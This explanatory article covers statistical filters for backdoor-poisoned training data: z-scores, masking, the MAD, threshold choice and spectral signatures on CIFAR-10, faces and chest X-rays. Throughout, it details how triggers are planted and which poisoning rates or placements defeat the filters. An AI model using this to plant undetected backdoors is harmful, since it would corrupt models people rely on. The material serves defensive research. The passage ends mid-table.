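# Statistical outlier detection of backdoor-poisoned training data, and how the trigger's placement affects it

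## Poisoned training data, outlier scores and thresholds

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of a machine-learning model's training data. In a backdoor attack, one form of data poisoning, the attacker wants the model to behave normally except when a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in its input. Developers often gather training data from the web or from crowd workers, so an attacker may be able to alter some of it without access to the model or the training code. Some defences search the data for the altered samples. They give each sample an outlier score, which measures how unusual it is, and delete the samples whose score passes a threshold. Some scores are based on the raw input and others on features, the numbers that a model's inner layers compute from a sample.

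### A white patch in the corner

CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, has 50,000 training photographs of 32×32 pixels, with 5,000 in each of ten classes. Suppose an attacker takes 500 pictures of trucks, ships and dogs, paints a white square of 3×3 pixels into one corner of each, and changes their labels to "cat". The 500 pictures are the poisoned samples, the white square is the trigger, and "cat" is the target class. The square is the only thing in these pictures that reliably predicts the label "cat", so the model learns to associate the two while also learning the normal features of each class. It classifies ordinary photographs about as well as it would have without the poisoning, so a routine accuracy test doesn't reveal the attack. But it classifies a truck with the white square as "cat". The attack success rate is the share of test inputs with the trigger that receive the attacker's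 label.

The recipe goes back to *BadNets* (2017), which used a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower as triggers on traffic signs. All three models misclassified more than 90% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs, while their average accuracy on clean images stayed close to that of an untampered model. Researchers still use the patch as a baseline. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) describes 200 CIFAR-10 models trained on data in which between 5% and 50% of the images were poisoned with an opaque white 3×3 corner patch.

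In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters only pictures that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels correct. One version, in *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023), puts a white 3×3 square in each corner of 2,500 pictures, half of the target class.

Trigger placement means where in the sample the trigger sits. In an image it is a position in the frame, and in a recording it is a moment. The attack in *Temporal Poisoning* (2026), for example, works by shifting events in time. In a table, placement is the choice of columns that carry the attacker's values, and in a text it is the beginning, the end or somewhere between. Experimenters can vary placement between attacks or from sample to sample within one attack. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* includes an attack with a 3×3 patch whose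 location is chosen at random and then kept the same in every triggered image. Comparing several such attacks shows whether one position works better for the attacker than another, but not what happens when the patch moves from image to image within a single attack.

### What placement can change

"Placement matters" can mean that the trigger's placement affects the attack's success, the detection of poisoned samples, or the detection of the poisoned class. These are separate measurements, and a finding about one does not apply to the others.

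The evidence on whether trigger position affects attack success is mixed. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested an image trigger in the four corners, in the centre and at random positions, at four sizes from 15×15 to 30×30 pixels, and the attack worked in every combination. Success varied with position in *BadGraph* (2025), an attack on a model that generates graphs from written descriptions. With 34% of the training data poisoned, attack success was 82.0% when the trigger phrase came at the start of the description, 71.1% when it was placed at random and 66.2% when it came at the end. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) offers a partial explanation of why position could matter, which is that backdoors take hold best when the trigger lies along directions in which the clean data vary little. It also found that attack success peaks at a finite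 trigger strength and then declines.

That placement may also make the poisoned images easier to filter out. If the corner pixels of clean photographs hardly vary, a white patch there should suit the attacker, but it should also stand out on any score that divides each pixel's deviation by its usual spread. An experiment that measures only attack success cannot show whether a filter would catch the patch.

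A defender can also flag whole classes instead of individual samples, by computing one number per class and checking whether any class stands out. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu (2019) do this for radio signal labels in *Trojan Attacks on Wireless Signal Classification with Adversarial Machine Learning*. In the cat example, a correctly flagged class still contains 5,500 pictures, 5,000 of them genuine cats. *UMD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) has no access to the training data. It inspects a finished model and identifies the pairs of source and target classes that a backdoor connects, so even a perfect result doesn't show which samples to delete. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) screens the classes first, then scores individual samples only in classes that fail the screen. It keeps every sample in the other classes, so if the screen misses the poisoned class, all the poison stays in the training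 data.

### Z-scores and masking

The most familiar outlier score is the z-score, the distance of a value from the mean in units of the standard deviation:

z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

A common rule flags any sample with a z-score beyond 3. Suppose ten samples have raw measurements of 9, 10, 10, 11, 12, 10, 9, 11, 30 and 30, and the two 30s are poisoned. The mean of all ten is 14.2 and the standard deviation is 7.9, so each 30 has a z-score of (30 − 14.2) / 7.9, or about 2.0. (Dividing by n − 1 rather than n in the standard deviation gives 1.9.) The rule therefore misses both poisoned samples, even though they are far from the other eight.

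The 30s themselves raised the mean and standard deviation used to score them. The eight ordinary values alone have a mean of 10.25 and a standard deviation just under 1, which would put a 30 about 20 standard deviations from the mean. Outliers can inflate the mean and standard deviation so much that they no longer look extreme, an effect statisticians call masking. Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017) give an example with a single bad value in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*. Of five length measurements that should all be near 6.3, one has a misplaced decimal point and reads 63.1. Its z-score is 1.79, below their cut-off of 2.5.

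Making the poison more extreme does not help the defender. Suppose a share p of the samples is poisoned, all poisoned samples lie at the same distance D from the clean ones, and the clean ones do not vary at all. The mean then sits pD above the clean values and the standard deviation is D√(p(1 − p)). Dividing one distance by the other makes D cancel, and the z-score of every poisoned sample is

z = √((1 − p) / p)

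With two poisoned samples in ten, this comes to exactly 2. Raising their values from 30 to 3,000 does not raise their z-scores above 2, and variation among the clean samples lowers them.

The ceiling depends on which samples go into the mean. The next table applies the formula to CIFAR-10 when the attacker relabels pictures from the other nine classes and adds them to a target class of 5,000 clean pictures.

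| Poisoned pictures | Share of whole dataset | Share of target class | Highest z, scored over whole dataset | Highest z, scored within target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.5% | 4.8% | 14.1 | 4.5 |
| 500 | 1% | 9.1% | 9.9 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 16.7% | 7.0 | 2.2 |
| 2,500 | 5% | 33.3% | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| 5,000 | 10% | 50% | 3.0 | 1.0 |

A poisoning rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it refers to the whole dataset or to the target class. When 2% of the dataset is poisoned, a threshold of 3 within the target class cannot catch poisoned pictures that share one score, however unusual they look. Scoring all classes together raises the maximum score these pictures can reach, but it also widens the spread, because clean pictures of different classes, such as cats and ships, differ from each other.

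### The median absolute deviation

The usual remedy is to replace the mean and standard deviation with statistics that a few extreme values barely change. The median replaces the mean, and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of the values' distances from their median, replaces the standard deviation.

In the example the median is 10.5. Five of the ten values lie 0.5 away from it, three lie 1.5 away and the two 30s lie 19.5 away, so the MAD is 1.0. A value's anomaly index is its distance from the median divided by the MAD, which is 19.5 for the 30s. Most authors first multiply the MAD by 1.4826, which lowers the index to 13.2. Either way, the 30s are far above any reasonable threshold, and no other value has an index above 1.5.

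Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 puts it on the scale of a standard deviation. Half of the values in a normal distribution lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the median, so the MAD is 0.6745 standard deviations, and 1 / 0.6745 = 1.4826. *LaRA* (2026) gives the constant as 1/Φ⁻¹(0.75), where Φ⁻¹(0.75) is the point below which 75% of a standard normal distribution lies. With this scaling, a cut at 3 means about the same under both rules if the clean scores are roughly normal. Without it, a cut at 2 MADs from the median would flag nearly 18% of normally distributed values instead of about 4.6%.

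An estimate's breakdown point measures its resistance to outliers. Rousseeuw and Hubert define it as the smallest share of the data that must be replaced to move the estimate arbitrarily far. The mean and the standard deviation have a breakdown point of effectively 0%, because a single extreme value can move them that far. The median and the MAD have a breakdown point of 50%, the highest possible, because beyond that the clean data are no longer the majority.

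The rule's resistance weakens before that point. If two more of the ordinary values in the example become 30s, so that four of the ten are poisoned, the scaled score of a 30 falls from 13.2 to 6.2. With five poisoned, it falls to 0.7 and the rule flags none of them. Backdoor experiments reach such shares. The clean-label attack with four white squares poisons exactly half of its target class. In *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks*, any model trained on a dataset that is more than about 10% poisoned has a target class with more stamped pictures than genuine ones. A MAD rule applied inside that class would treat the poison as normal and flag the clean pictures.

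The MAD also fails when it shrinks to zero. This happens if more than half of the values are identical, because the median then equals that common value and more than half of the distances from it are zero. Calculating the score then requires dividing by zero. In robust statistics, a spread shrinking to zero is called implosion, and one growing without limit is called explosion. *Robust measures of dispersion for circular data with an anomaly detection rule* (2026) defines both terms formally.

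Sources disagree about how serious this is. user603, a contributor to Stack Exchange's statistics forum, argues that the method still works, because if most of the sample sits at one value, everything else really is infinitely far from the pattern, and defining 0/0 as 0 is enough. Oracle's software documentation, *Median and Median Absolute Deviation Method (MAD)*, describes the same behaviour as a limitation, because the rule flags any value that differs at all.

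Oracle's concern is the relevant one for a poison filter. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, studied an attack that flips 1,500 of CIFAR-10's labels without changing the images. One of their scores measures how much better some other class fits an image than its assigned class does. With one set of flipped labels, 91.9% of the training images scored exactly zero. Dey and Islam did not apply a MAD rule to these scores, but if they had, the MAD would have been zero and the rule would have flagged every image with a nonzero score. That is about 4,050 images, at least 2,550 of them clean.

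The remedy is to set a floor under the MAD. Yang and colleagues divide by the MAD or a small positive constant, whichever is larger. *Fault Inception Detection in Real-World Disturbance Data for Power System Protection* (2026), which uses the MAD to counter masking in electrical measurements, instead adds a small constant to 1.4826 times the MAD. Both methods prevent division by zero, but the size of the constant also matters. For example, six 10s, an 11, a 12 and two 30s have a median of 10 and a MAD of 0. With a floor of 0.001, the harmless 11 scores 1,000. With a floor of 1, the 11 scores 1, the 12 scores 2 and the 30s score 20, so a threshold of 3 separates the 30s from the rest. A useful floor has to reflect how much clean data ordinarily vary, which can't be estimated from a MAD of zero.

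### Choosing the threshold

After scoring the samples, a defender has to choose a threshold. The simplest choice is a fixed multiple of the spread. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu use 2, Rousseeuw and Hubert use 2.5, and Oracle's default is 3. This rule needs no estimate of how many samples the attacker poisoned, and it may delete very little from a clean dataset. It assumes that there are too few poisoned samples to distort the measure of spread, which means fewer than half of the samples scored together for the MAD and far fewer for the standard deviation. It also assumes a distribution for the clean scores. If they are normally distributed and the spread is estimated correctly, about 2,275 of 50,000 clean samples will fall beyond 2, about 620 beyond 2.5 and about 135 beyond 3, counting both sides. More will fall beyond these thresholds if the scores have heavier tails.

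Davaslioglu and Sagduyu write that a point with an anomaly index above 2 has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier. This is incorrect. About 95% of clean, normally distributed values fall below a scaled index of 2, but that doesn't determine what share of the values above 2 is poisoned. If 500 of 50,000 samples were poisoned and all 500 scored above 2, about 18% of the samples above 2 would be poisoned.

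If the threshold is a constant multiple, a clean value is more likely to exceed it by chance among 50,000 samples than among ten classes. Xiang and colleagues therefore raise the threshold with the number N of clean statistics, so that the largest of N normally distributed values stays below it with probability 95%. Their threshold is Φ⁻¹(0.95^(1/N)), which is about 2.6 for ten values, 3.3 for ninety and 4.75 for 50,000. This strictness makes sense when judging a whole model, because a single false alarm is enough to flag a clean model as backdoored. It is less necessary when filtering training images if losing a few clean ones is acceptable.

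Other defenders remove a fixed share of samples, for example the 5% with the highest scores. This works for any scale or distribution of scores because only their order matters, but it requires a good estimate of the number of poisoned samples. On CIFAR-10, 5% is 2,500 images. If 500 images carry the patch, the filter deletes at least 2,000 clean ones, and if 5,000 carry it, at least half of them remain in the training set. If there was no attack, all 2,500 deleted images are clean. Dey and Islam point out that SPECTRE, a published defence that scores learned features, uses the number of poisoned samples to decide how many to remove, which no real defender knows.

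How many flipped labels a filter catches also depends on which classes it removes images from. Dey and Islam had SPECTRE remove the 2,728 highest-scoring images across all classes. Of these, 2,372 were outside the class that held all but one of the 1,500 flipped labels, and the filter caught 23% of the flipped labels. Removing the same number of images from that class alone caught 80%. SPECTRE fits each class separately, so its scores are not comparable between classes. A defender who does not know the target class has to remove a share of every class, which comes to 10,000 images at 20% per class.

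How experimenters assemble the data can also make a filter's task easier or harder. In *Temporal Poisoning*, the attack poisons 10% of the data, but the pool that the filters inspect holds 592 poisoned and at most 3,000 clean samples, a poisoning rate of about 16.5%. The experimenters derive one filter's removal budget from this higher rate.

The remaining option is to score trusted data, known to be clean, and set the threshold at a high quantile of those scores, such as the 95th percentile. This fixes the expected share of clean samples lost without assuming anything about the number of poisoned samples. The trusted data must be free of poison and resemble the clean part of the data under inspection. Neither condition is trivial to meet, and Dey and Islam assume that the defender has no trusted data.

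A small trusted set may be enough to set the threshold. *RPP* (2026) calibrated one on 100 to 600 clean CIFAR-10 images and measured the share of other clean images it wrongly flagged, with 300 repetitions per setting. For a target of 5%, the 95th percentile of that share was between 4.0% and 5.5% across settings, always below the theoretical bound of 5.2% to 6.0%. Very small sets require an assumption about how the scores are distributed, because thirty scores are too few to locate the top 1% directly. Yang and colleagues, who use thirty clean images per class, take the mean and standard deviation of the trusted scores and add a margin from Student's t-distribution, which allows for the uncertainty of small samples. At their 1% setting, the threshold is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. This is again a z-score rule, but poisoned samples cannot mask themselves by inflating the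 mean and standard deviation, because both are computed only from trusted samples.

Whatever threshold rule a defender uses, the attacker still chooses the poisoning rate. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) tested each attack at the lowest poisoning rate that still gave about 90% attack success. Detection was substantially harder at these rates than at the much higher ones used in the papers that introduced the defences. A filter's results against 10% poisoning are therefore weak evidence of how well it would detect an attack that needs far less.

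### Counting hits and false alarms

The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of poisoned samples that the filter flags. The false positive rate is the share of clean samples that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged samples that are poisoned. It can't be calculated from the other two rates alone, because it also depends on how rare poisoned samples are in the data.

If a filter catches all 500 stamped pictures among the 50,000 in the earlier example, at a false positive rate of 2%, it also flags 990 of the 49,500 clean pictures. Its precision is then 500 / 1,490, or about 34%. At the same two rates, precision would be below 5% with only 50 poisoned pictures and about 85% with 5,000. A defender who only wants a clean training set may accept losing 990 clean pictures, which is 2% of the data. Tracing the attacker through the flagged pictures is harder, because about two-thirds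 of them are clean.

Many papers report a score's AUROC, the probability that a random poisoned sample scores higher than a random clean one, with 0.5 for chance. AUROC needs no threshold, which makes scores easy to compare but leaves out the threshold's effect. In the ten-number example the z-score has a perfect AUROC of 1, because both 30s outrank every ordinary value, but a threshold of 3 catches neither. A fairly high AUROC can also go with the loss of many clean images. On one of the label sets that Dey and Islam tested, ranking images by the trained model's own error gave an AUROC of 0.893, but catching 90% of the flipped labels meant deleting 14,382 clean images. Using a score with an AUROC of 0.996 meant deleting only 69. The area under the precision-recall curve puts more weight on the top of the ranking, where the deletions happen, and it separates these two scores far more widely,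 at 0.355 against 0.976. But it doesn't reliably predict protection either. In several of Dey and Islam's comparisons, the attack succeeded more often on the model retrained using the score with the larger area, and they advise judging a defence by the retrained model.

A filter also needs to be tested on data without any poison. Recall is meaningless there, as *GradSentry* (2026) notes in its own tests on clean data, so the figure to report is the share of clean samples that the filter keeps. Results can vary widely between training runs. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested a detector on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 with five random training seeds. The detector flagged nothing in three runs, and 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000 images in the other two.

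The composition of the data can matter as much as chance, because an outlier score compares each sample with the rest of the pool. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for captioned images, removed between 5% and 10% of clean single-source collections. It removed 20% of an equal mixture of clean data from several sources, including 5.7% of the images from one source and 41.4% of those from another. When it examined that second source alone, it removed only 5%.

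## Distance from the average image: an early test on raw pixels

The simplest outlier score for an image is the distance between its pixels and those of the average image. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, tested this score against two of their most powerful attacks on face recognition. They averaged the whole training set pixel by pixel and computed each image's Euclidean distance from that average. They then deleted the 5% of images farthest away, but this removed no poisoned samples.

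### The faces and the triggers

Chen and colleagues used images of faces from YouTube videos. After they dropped people with fewer than 100 images, they had about 600,000 images of 1,283 people, and each person was a class. For one of their two networks, they resized the images to 47×55 pixels with three colour channels, or 7,755 numbers per image.

One of their four attacks uses a single photograph as the trigger. The attacker makes five copies of it, adds a random number between −5 and 5 to every pixel value (on a scale of 0 to 255), and labels the copies with another person's name. Five copies among 600,000 images gave 100% attack success in all ten repetitions.

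The other three attacks use a pattern that can be added to any face image. The blended attack mixes a Hello Kitty cartoon or random noise faintly into the whole picture. The accessory attack pastes on a pair of glasses. The blended accessory attack pastes the glasses at 20% opacity in the training images, so a human inspector would struggle to notice them, and at full opacity when the attacker uses the backdoor. With medium-sized purple sunglasses, 57 poisoned samples were enough for more than 90% success. The distance filter was tested against the single-photograph attack and the blended accessory attack.

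Neither attack gives such a filter much to find. The copied photographs are ordinary faces with the wrong name, and the score ignores names. The faint glasses can even bring a picture closer to the average. Suppose the clean values at some pixel have mean m and standard deviation σ, and the glasses have the value k there. Blending at opacity α changes the expected squared distance from m at that pixel from σ² to

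(1 − α)²σ² + α²(k − m)²

At 20% opacity this is 0.64σ² + 0.04(k − m)², which exceeds σ² only if the glasses differ from the average face by more than 3σ. If σ were 60 on the 0–255 scale, the difference would have to exceed 180, and no colour is that far from a mid-grey average.

Still, a count of zero is weaker evidence than it seems. Chen and colleagues do not say how many poisoned samples this test used. Five near-identical copies of one photograph lie almost equally far from the average, so the filter keeps or deletes them together, and a randomly chosen photograph has a 95% chance of being kept. The result for the glasses is more informative, because if there were 57 such samples, a filter that deleted 5% of the images at random would miss all of them only about one time in twenty.

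### The arithmetic of a small patch

An opaque white patch should be easier to find than faint glasses. The following illustrative calculation uses the 3×3 corner patch on a 32×32 colour image, with pixel values between 0 and 1. It assumes that every value has a mean of 0.48 and a standard deviation of 0.25 across the dataset, which is roughly right for CIFAR-10.

The image has 3,072 values, so the expected squared distance of a clean image from the average is 3,072 × 0.25² = 192. The patch sets 27 of those values to 1. Each then contributes 0.52², or 0.27, instead of 0.0625 on average. The squared distance rises by 5.6, or about 3%, and the distance goes from 13.9 to 14.1.

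Clean images differ from each other by much more than that, because neighbouring pixels tend to be bright or dark together. A snow scene, for example, is far from the average in nearly every pixel even without a patch. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (2023) used a filter that measured each CIFAR-10 image's distance from the mean of its class and deleted every image beyond 18, about 12% of the data. If the pixel values there also ran from 0 to 1, the cut-off was a squared distance of 324, and an average patch would push an image past it only if the image was already above 318.

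After the deletion, the patch attack still succeeded 90.7% of the time, down from 93.6%, and a blended attack succeeded 84.2% of the time, down from 86.5%. The filter stopped neither attack, but it may still have caught a good part of the poison, because deleting half of the poisoned images could leave the success rate almost unchanged. In the same paper's tests of the poisoning rate, the patch attack succeeded 93.6% of the time with 100 poisoned images and 91.8% with 50.

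The trigger's size and colour also affect this distance. Under the same assumptions, an 8×8 white patch adds 21% to the squared distance, while a 3×3 patch on a 224×224 photograph adds 0.06%. A patch in exactly the average colour brings the image slightly closer to the mean.

Raw pixels also failed with a more refined score than simple distance. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used a score based on the direction in which a class varies most. Their triggers were single pixels and small X and L shapes. On raw CIFAR-10 pixels, the score did not separate 500 poisoned images well enough from the 5,000 clean images that shared their label. Turning off the random flips and shifts that normally vary training images, so that the trigger stayed in one place, did not help.

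### Where the patch sits

Euclidean distance gives every pixel the same weight, so moving a white patch around a photograph changes the distance little as long as the average image is a similar grey everywhere. The patch's position matters more if the images have a black border, as scans often do. A white patch on that border adds about 27 to the squared distance, compared with 5.6 in the example above.

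Placement has a much larger effect on a z-score computed separately for each pixel. The next table uses invented but plausible figures for one white value in the patch.

| Position of the white patch | Mean at that pixel | Standard deviation | Z-score of white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner of a photograph, often bright sky | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.0 |
| Middle of a photograph | 0.48 | 0.25 | 2.1 |
| Black border, same place in 1% of all images | 0.01 | 0.10 | 9.9 |
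| Black border, 1% of all images, spread evenly over ten separate places | 0.001 | 0.032 | 31.6 |

No threshold can isolate the patch in the photographs. Pixel values cannot exceed 1, so a white cloud in the middle of a clean picture gets the same score as the trigger, 2.1. White is rare on the border, where clean images are black, so a white trigger stands out there.

The two border rows also show masking at a single pixel. That pixel is black in every clean image, so the z-score of the poisoned images falls as more of them share the position. Spreading the patch over ten positions leaves a tenth as many poisoned images at each, and the score more than triples. Varying the placement therefore helps the defender with this score. The MAD would avoid the masking, but it would need a floor at a pixel that is nearly always black.

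### Averaging the pixels or taking the largest

A filter must combine thousands of pixel scores into one number per image. If it averages their absolute values, a clean image with normally distributed pixels scores about 0.8. The fixed border patch has 27 values at 9.9 among 3,072, which raises the average by less than 0.09. Ordinary differences in brightness and contrast can easily hide that increase. Averaging the squares preserves more of the signal, since the patch then adds about 0.87 to a typical value of 1. Taking the maximum preserves all of it and gives the image a score of 9.9.

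The measured size of real triggers also depends on the choice of distance. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, compared images before and after adding the trigger. On CIFAR-10, the absolute changes summed to 13.2 for a patch and 230 for a blended pattern, about 17 times as much. The Euclidean distances were closer, at 2.84 for the patch and 4.92 for the blend. The largest change to any single value was greater for the patch, at 0.811 compared with 0.191 for the blend. These figures measure the size of the alteration, not the detection rate, since a real filter has no clean original to compare with.

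Tajalli and colleagues also measured an adaptive patch attack that, like the faint glasses, uses a weaker trigger in training than in deployment. The trigger's Euclidean size was 2.06 in the training images and 6.77 in the test images, so a filter on the training data has only the weaker version to detect.

Using the maximum z-score increases false alarms, because every pixel is another chance for a clean image to look unusual. If the 3,072 values were independent and normally distributed, a clean image would have about eight z-scores beyond 3 in either direction, and almost every clean image would be flagged. The formula that Xiang and colleagues use to allow for many comparisons would raise the threshold to about 4.15, which the border patch, at 9.9, would still exceed.

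Borders in real images vary more than this. If one clean image in a thousand has an off-centre subject that puts a white pixel at some border position the attacker never used, that pixel scores 31.6, well above the patch. A maximum rule can therefore flag a harmless image because of a single unusual pixel, and each image has thousands of pixels where this could happen. Defences against patches have often used a different approach. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, describes methods that look for small regions that strongly influence the model's decision. One of them, SentiNet, pastes such a region onto other images to check whether it changes their classification as well.

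### Poison that does lie far away

Distance filters did much better in a different setting. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2018) studied attacks that have no trigger or target class and aim only to raise a classifier's overall error. The classifier was linear, meaning that it multiplies each feature x by a weight w, adds up the products and a constant b, and decides by the sign of the total.

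The attacker first mislabels genuine examples. The algorithm then moves each point, step by step, in the direction that most increases the error on a separate set of data, retraining the classifier as it goes. Only the permitted range of each feature limits the movement.

This procedure tends to drive the points outwards. The classifier learns by minimising the squared error (w·x + b − y)²/2, where y is the label, and one point's pull on the weights is

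(w·x + b − y)x

Both factors can grow as the point moves away from the data, so an attacker who can add only a few points has the most effect with distant ones. In a two-dimensional demonstration by Paudice and colleagues, the two classes were centred at −1.5 and 1.5, and the poisoned point moved until it reached the edge of the permitted range, a box from −4 to 4. A backdoor trigger has to appear consistently with the target label, and a small or faint pattern can do that, so the poisoned images don't need to be far from the rest of the data.

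The filter used a separate set of trusted data. It scored each new point by its distance to trusted points of the same class and deleted the point if its score exceeded a high percentile of the trusted points' own scores. One version measured the distance to the nearest of 20 randomly drawn trusted points. Paudice and colleagues tested this version on distinguishing handwritten 1s from 7s in MNIST, a standard set of 28×28 digit images, with 800 clean training images and 800 trusted ones. Adding poisoned points equal to 20% of the training set raised the error from 3.7% to 39.1%. With the filter set at the 99th percentile, the error was 7.0%, still nearly double the original.

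On spam e-mails described by 54 yes-or-no word features, the same amount of poison raised the error from 11.2% to 19.5%. A filter based on the distance to the fifth-nearest trusted e-mail kept the error at 11.4% at every poisoning rate from 0% to 20%, which suggests that almost no harmful points got through.

Paudice and colleagues had two advantages over the face-recognition test: trusted data for each class, and poison that lay far from the genuine data. Their experiments with flipped labels help to separate the two, because they used the same filter against a different attack. When they flipped the labels of randomly chosen e-mails, at the 20% level, the error was 18.0%, and the filter reduced it only to 14.9%. A mislabelled e-mail is still a real e-mail, so it tends to lie closer to the genuine e-mails of its new class than an optimised point does. The copied photographs in the face-recognition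 attack are much more like these mislabelled e-mails than like the optimised points.

The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) offers a different explanation, that outlier detection on raw inputs works only for simple data with few dimensions. Simplicity probably matters, since two kinds of centred digit vary much less than photographs do. But the digits have 784 features, almost as many as there were trusted images, and the filter still removed most of the damage, so the number of dimensions cannot be the only explanation.

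The success also depended on the attacker not accounting for the filter. Paudice and colleagues point out that attackers could choose points that do less damage but are harder to detect. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) examines such attacks on models that predict a number instead of a class.

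## Spectral signatures on CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays

The score that failed on raw CIFAR-10 pixels works far better on the features of a trained network. Tran and colleagues call the pattern it detects a spectral signature. The trigger predicts the attacker's label well, so training favours features that respond strongly to it. A poisoned image that differs from a clean one by a single pixel can therefore lie far from the rest of its class in feature space.

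Researchers still test new attacks against the method. *Temporal Poisoning* tested it on triggers placed in time, and *CatBack* (2025) tested it on triggers in tabular data, where it failed in more than 75% of cases. In *SCRUB-FL* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026), a defence for models that many participants train jointly, each participant uses the method to pick out suspicious samples.

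### The direction of greatest variation

The filter works on one class at a time:

1. Train a network on the suspect data, poison included.
2. Run every training image of the class through the network and record its features in a late layer.
3. Subtract the class's average feature vector from each image's vector.
4. Find the direction v along which these centred vectors vary most.
5. Score each image by its squared projection onto that direction: ((features − class mean) · v)².
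6. Assume that at most a share ε of the class is poisoned, and delete the 1.5ε share with the highest scores.

After doing this for every class, the defender trains a new network on the remaining data. Tran and colleagues used features from the second-to-last block of a ResNet, a common type of image network, because doing so removed the most poison on average. They also tried simpler scores on the same features, but the length of the feature vector only partly separated poisoned examples from clean ones, and projection onto a random direction did no better.

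The factor of 1.5 leaves room for clean images that happen to score high, but it also increases the number of clean images deleted. A defender who allows for 500 poisoned images per class deletes 750 from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes, or 7,500 in total. If the attacker poisoned 500 images, at least 7,000 of the deleted images are clean.

Tran and colleagues also give a condition that guarantees the score works. Let ε be the poisoned share of the images, and suppose that neither the clean nor the poisoned features have a standard deviation above σ in any direction. If the averages of the two groups are at least σ√(6/ε) apart, some cut-off on the projection misclassifies less than a fraction ε of each group. With 500 poisoned images added to 5,000 clean ones, ε is 9.1% and the required distance is 8.1σ. The guarantee covers only values of ε below one half, and it weakens as ε grows. When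 ε is one third, it allows almost a third of each group to be misclassified.

In practice, the score can succeed at smaller distances. When Tran and colleagues added mislabelled planes to the class of birds, the class mean moved by 6.2. If the planes made up one eleventh of the class, their mean was about 68 (11 × 6.2) from the birds' mean. The birds' standard deviation was about 17 in their most variable direction, so the gap was only about 4σ. Tran and colleagues still found a clear separation between the scores.

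### Triggers of random shape, position and colour

Tran and colleagues chose a few triggers by hand and drew the shape, position and colour of the rest at random. They added 250 or 500 triggered images to a target class of 5,000 and called these rates 5% and 10%. The triggered images make up about 0.5% or 1% of the whole dataset.

The full results cover 18 triggers. With 500 poisoned images, the filter left at most seven in the data, and none for 11 of the triggers. With 250, it left none for nine triggers, but 57 for one and 24 for another. After retraining, each trigger fooled the network at most 1.5 percentage points more often than it fooled a network trained on clean data.

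The filter did worst against the two weakest attacks, which had succeeded only 74.2% and 83.3% of the time before filtering. This is consistent with the idea that the filter depends on how strongly the network has learned the trigger. A more varied class did not make the filter less effective. When Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one "pets" class and poisoned it with cars, the filter removed every poisoned image in all eight runs.

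These experiments varied the trigger's position, shape and colour together, and often the classes as well. They show that the filter works for triggers in many places, but not whether it works less well in some places than in others. The random flips and shifts during training also moved every trigger, even one with a single assigned position.

### A fixed patch at three poisoning rates

In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Suresh Tamang kept the trigger fixed and varied the amount of poison. The trigger was a white 3×3 patch two pixels in from the bottom and right edges. Tamang stamped it on 1%, 5% or 10% of all training images, all from outside the target class, and changed their labels to that class. For each setting, Tamang did five training runs with different random seeds and no random flips or shifts.

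Besides CIFAR-10, Tamang used PneumoniaMNIST, whose training set has 4,708 small chest X-rays, with and without pneumonia. The target was the smaller class, the X-rays without pneumonia, so the backdoor makes the model label sick patients as healthy. The table gives averages over the five runs. The last column is for activation clustering, a related filter discussed below.

| Data | Poisoned share of whole dataset | Attack success | Spectral AUROC | Recall of activation clustering |
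|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 91.7% | 0.934 | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 96.5% | 0.811 | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 97.2% | 0.545 | 0% |
| Chest X-rays | 1% | 98.9% | 0.986 | 99.6% |
| Chest X-rays | 5% | 99.9% | 0.940 | 99.8% |
| Chest X-rays | 10% | 100% | 0.894 | 99.5% |

Tamang's 1% and Tran and colleagues' 10% both amount to 500 CIFAR-10 images. Tamang's 10% is 5,000 images, far more than Tran and colleagues tested, so the failure at that level does not contradict their results. It shows that a backdoor can work almost perfectly while the spectral score is barely better than chance.

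One of the five X-ray networks at 10% poisoning classified only 46.8% of clean test images correctly, below the 64.2% it would have scored by always answering "pneumonia". Its attack success therefore means little, although clustering still caught 468 of the 471 poisoned X-rays in that run.

The AUROC column understates how well the spectral score detects poison. Tamang replaced each score with its rank within its own class, from 0 to 1, then compared poisoned images with the clean images of all classes together. Even a class with no poison has top-ranked images. If half of the target class is poisoned, a perfect score puts the poisoned images in the top half of that class, with an average rank of 0.75, but a quarter of the clean images in the other nine classes also rank above 0.75.

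The effect is easy to calculate. Let a be the AUROC within the target class, w the share of all clean images that belong to that class, and ε the poisoned share of the class. The AUROC over all classes is then

wa + (1 − w)(ε/2 + (1 − ε)a)

With a = 1, this formula gives the best AUROC any score could have reached. Substituting the reported AUROC and solving for a gives the separation within the target class, which is what matters for a class-by-class filter.

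| Data | Poisoned share of whole dataset | Poisoned share of target class | Best possible AUROC | Reported AUROC | AUROC within target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9.1% | 0.96 | 0.934 | 0.97 |
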